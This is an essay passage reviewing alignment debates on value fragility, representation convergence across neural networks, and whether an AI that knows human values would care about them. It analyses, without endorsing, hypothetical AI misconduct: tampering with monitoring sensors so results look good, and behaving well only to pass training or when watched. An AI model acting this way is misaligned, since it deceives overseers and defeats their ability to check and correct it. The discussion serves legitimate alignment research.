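Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two alignment researchers who wrote a reply to Grace, agree that some small errors are harmless. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of an outcome $s$, and $U'(s)$ the value that the system has learned to assign to it. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s^*$ is the best outcome and $s'$ is the one that the system rates highest, then

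$$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \varepsilon \ge U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

On a 100-point scale, a system that is never wrong by more than one point therefore loses at most two points.

Jenner and Treutlein expect a different kind of error, in which the system is almost perfect in situations people easily understand but completely wrong in some others. For example, a system might rate every plan correctly except for one in a million, which it rates at 101 although it is worth nothing. Its average error would be about 0.0001 points, but if it searched through all the plans, it would choose the worthless one. Training mostly reduces average error on familiar examples, so good results in training don't rule out such errors.

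Jenner and Treutlein's main example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. The example responds to Grace, who wrote that she couldn't describe a set of values that was close to human values after a lot of training but still disastrous. A system could rate ordinary situations as people do but also rate the tampering highly. Grace had pointed out that differences between people's values are usually tolerable. Jenner and Treutlein reply that those differences are harmless, unlike the tampering, which presumably everyone would object to if they knew about it.

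Carlsmith sets out the general argument for fragility, known as extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values can agree across familiar cases, but an extreme search reaches outcomes where nothing keeps them in agreement. The best outcome by the slightly wrong values may then be no better than a random one by the right values. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it doesn't explain when and why the values stop agreeing.

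Carlsmith also points out that the argument would apply to people. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of bliss in a simulation, which are two of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday cases, but the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. If any small difference in values were fatal, most people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to one another. He thinks a great many people would do much better than that. This is a reason to doubt that every small difference is fatal, though it doesn't make an error like the one about sensors any safer.

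### Would different learners form the same concepts?

If the world's structure leads learners to certain concepts, they don't have to find the right one among countless alternatives. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Roughly, it holds that only a small amount of information about a system usually matters far away from it, and that many kinds of mind will learn the same summaries. For example, a litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but an engineer predicting how it pushes on a piston needs only its temperature, pressure and volume. An alien engineer would probably find the same three quantities useful.

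In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It predicts that as neural networks grow and improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards.

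Some of that evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. A common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1. If two networks' activations for $n$ pictures were pure noise, with $d$ numbers per picture, the simplest version of the score would still be about

$$\frac{d}{d + n}.$$

With 1,000 pictures, this is 0.09 for networks with 100 numbers per picture and 0.80 for networks with 4,000. Larger networks can therefore look more alike without having learned anything in common. Researchers may also compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score.

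In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling the data to estimate the scores that chance alone would produce. Shuffling might pair one network's activations for a picture of a cat with the other's for a bridge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after this correction, CKA and similar measures of overall structure largely stopped rising with model size. Measures of local structure kept rising. For each picture, these list the most similar pictures according to each network and count how many are on both lists. So larger networks were more alike in which pictures they placed close together, but largely not in how far apart they placed them.

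The question of overall structure remains open, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that applying the correction to the best match among layers can itself remove the upward trend.

Networks can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more similar to each other (CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared design, though the untrained models' score may also be partly due to the effect that makes noise look similar. Among the trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer, and was strongest on hard problems that the models failed to solve.

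*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models group concepts by meaning. Three of four models reliably grouped concepts related by topic, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that were worded differently. This fits the idea that models resemble each other because the same words appear together in their training texts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that models can share a statistical picture of their data without recovering the structure of reality.

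For values, it may not matter which explanation is right. Human values are facts about people, and text written by people contains a lot of evidence about them. Any model that predicts this text well will probably learn what people praise, fear and find dull, whether or not those categories would be natural to an alien. The case that human values are natural in the sense that other minds would come to hold them is much weaker. Yudkowsky argues that most systems that maximise something would explore only while exploring improved their results, then repeat the best option they had found. He thinks human boredom, which makes people want novelty for its own sake, is an accident of evolution. A system that never got bored could still predict accurately when a person will tire of a song.

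### Nobody can photograph a good future

A face generator learns from photographs, which are reliable evidence of how faces look. A system that learns values has to rely on what people say, choose or approve of, all of which contain mistakes. Several of Grace's readers raised this difference. People are very good at recognising faces but much worse at recognising good futures, so some plans may look wonderful to people, and to a model trained on their judgements, but be awful. One reader replied that people make mistakes with faces too, and that the bigger difference may be that they agree much more about what counts as a face than about what counts as a good future.

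Suppose one plan in 100 is excellent, and one in 1,000 is terrible but looks excellent to everyone. Then about 9 per cent of the plans that look excellent are terrible. Collecting more ratings of the plans won't reduce this figure, and ratings of how trustworthy a face looks have the same problem. Jenner and Treutlein consider this more serious than a shortage of training examples. Even a model that perfectly predicted which of two outcomes people would prefer would be unsafe to optimise, because people would prefer the one in which the sensors showed good news, even if the news was false.

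Wei Dai, who has long written about philosophy and AI risk, suggested in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* that AI might be bad at philosophy for reasons similar to those that made image generators bad at hands. At the time, image generators often drew hands with four or six fingers. Hands took up a small part of most training pictures, and clear examples were scarce. Good philosophy is also scarce and makes up a small proportion of training text. But anyone can spot a bad hand, anatomy is well understood, and developers can take more photographs of hands. With philosophy, people don't agree on what counts as good work, and nobody can quickly produce more of it.

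Generated hands have since improved a great deal, as Dai noted in a later comment. This fits his explanation, because developers could see the errors and collect better examples. It also suggests that the success with faces may be weak evidence that an AI could learn human values. Another participant in the discussion argued that faces were an early success because they are uniform, with two eyes, a nose and a mouth that usually point the same way, whereas almost nothing about a hand's position is fixed.

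In the same discussion, Wentworth also suspected that generated landscapes were just as wrong as the hands, but that people didn't notice because they are less sensitive to errors in landscapes. People may likewise fail to notice errors in plans that would reshape a society over centuries.

One reader asked why AI wouldn't learn philosophy from the existing literature and human feedback, and thought that people wouldn't willingly hand power to systems they knew to be incompetent. Dai replied that AI might produce persuasive bad arguments that people can't defend against, and that people might use new technology to lock in their current values before thinking them through. The reader's point holds for incompetence that people can detect, but it is less reassuring about bad arguments that look good.

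### Knowing what people value and caring about it

An AI could learn exactly what people value and still pursue something else. Con artists often understand their victims' wishes very well. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) accepts that understanding values differs from pursuing them. But he argues that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had also expected it to be hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, so that someone could build it into a machine.

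Barnett cites several of their earlier works. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a wish to get your mother out of a burning building is dangerous because it doesn't rule out blowing up the building. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* that keeps filling Mickey Mouse's cauldron until the room floods, and called this depiction "pretty realistic".

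Barnett argues that GPT-4 generally does what people mean and can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. Anyone can ask it for a judgment, which makes it more useful than a system that understands values but might lie about them or stay silent. He claims that specifying human values has turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers suggested, and that they should therefore be somewhat more optimistic. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

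Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because developers have to get the right goal into the system's preferences, which is harder when the goal is complicated.

Participants in the discussion restated the disagreement in terms of information. A 1,000-byte definition of happiness takes 8,000 bits to write out. If a system already has about a million concepts and one of them is what people value, picking out that concept takes only about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. Barnett accepted a summary along these lines, in which a short instruction to ask GPT what is good replaces the long definition. A critic objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and wouldn't make a superintelligence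 safe. Others answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a language model inside the system could use all the information the system has.

That answers the complaint about phone calls, but a short instruction can also specify the wrong concept. A system that has learned what people value has also learned what they will approve of, and an instruction specifying approval is about as short as one specifying values. The two differ when people are mistaken or deceived. If developers train the system on approval, the examples do not favor what people value over what they approve of.

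Yudkowsky and Soares now accept that nobody would have to list every human desire. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that it should be possible in principle to build an AI that aims at whatever people are trying to achieve. But they think current training methods are too crude for this, and that an AI that cares about people in a slightly wrong way could still do great harm. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They stress that these are illustrations, and the examples don't show how likely such mistakes are.

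Some participants questioned whether "knows but doesn't care" is a testable claim about current models. One asked what evidence would show that GPT-4 predicts human preferences instead of having them. In *Matthew Barnett's shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might only be predicting human morality, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises as a person's would.

Vojta Kovarik, another participant, offered a more practical standard. He thinks current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the question is whether more powerful ones will do so robustly. They would have to care about nothing else that conflicts with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep to them under much stronger optimisation. He would be more optimistic if, for example, someone built a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without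 separate filters on its input and output.

The experiments on emergent misalignment are discouraging by this standard, because a little narrow fine-tuning was enough to undermine GPT-4o's good behaviour. A model's good behaviour is therefore evidence about what currently guides it, but not about how firmly it is guided.

### What the analogy still supports

Even if Yudkowsky's critics concede that an AI could know human values without caring about them, generative models' success with faces is still evidence against one reason for pessimism, that values have too many parts for a machine to learn. Barnett draws a similar conclusion about language models. He thinks the complexity of values mainly shows that developers should have AI learn values instead of writing them out by hand.

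A learned description of values that contains rare but disastrous errors can still be useful to a system that doesn't search hard for the highest score. Grace suggested in the Hear This Idea interview that the genie in such stories should watch you have many good trips to a café and then repeat what it saw. This approach copies successful examples, as a face generator does, so the analogy with faces fits it well. It works for café trips because there are plenty of good ones to copy, but there are no examples of a superintelligence running a society well.

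A model that learns people's judgements will also learn any mistakes in them, but it could still reject many plans that nearly everyone recognises as terrible, such as the plan in Yudkowsky's story to blow up the building with the mother inside. It would be less reliable for plans whose harm is hidden from people.

If a system can know human values without acting on them, success with faces is no evidence of what the system will do. A face generator is trained only to produce realistic faces, so its output directly shows what it has learned to do. But an AI that understands its situation could also behave well in order to get through training, as Grace acknowledged. To rule that out, developers would need evidence from inside the system, or from situations in which it could gain by behaving badly and didn't know that anyone was watching.
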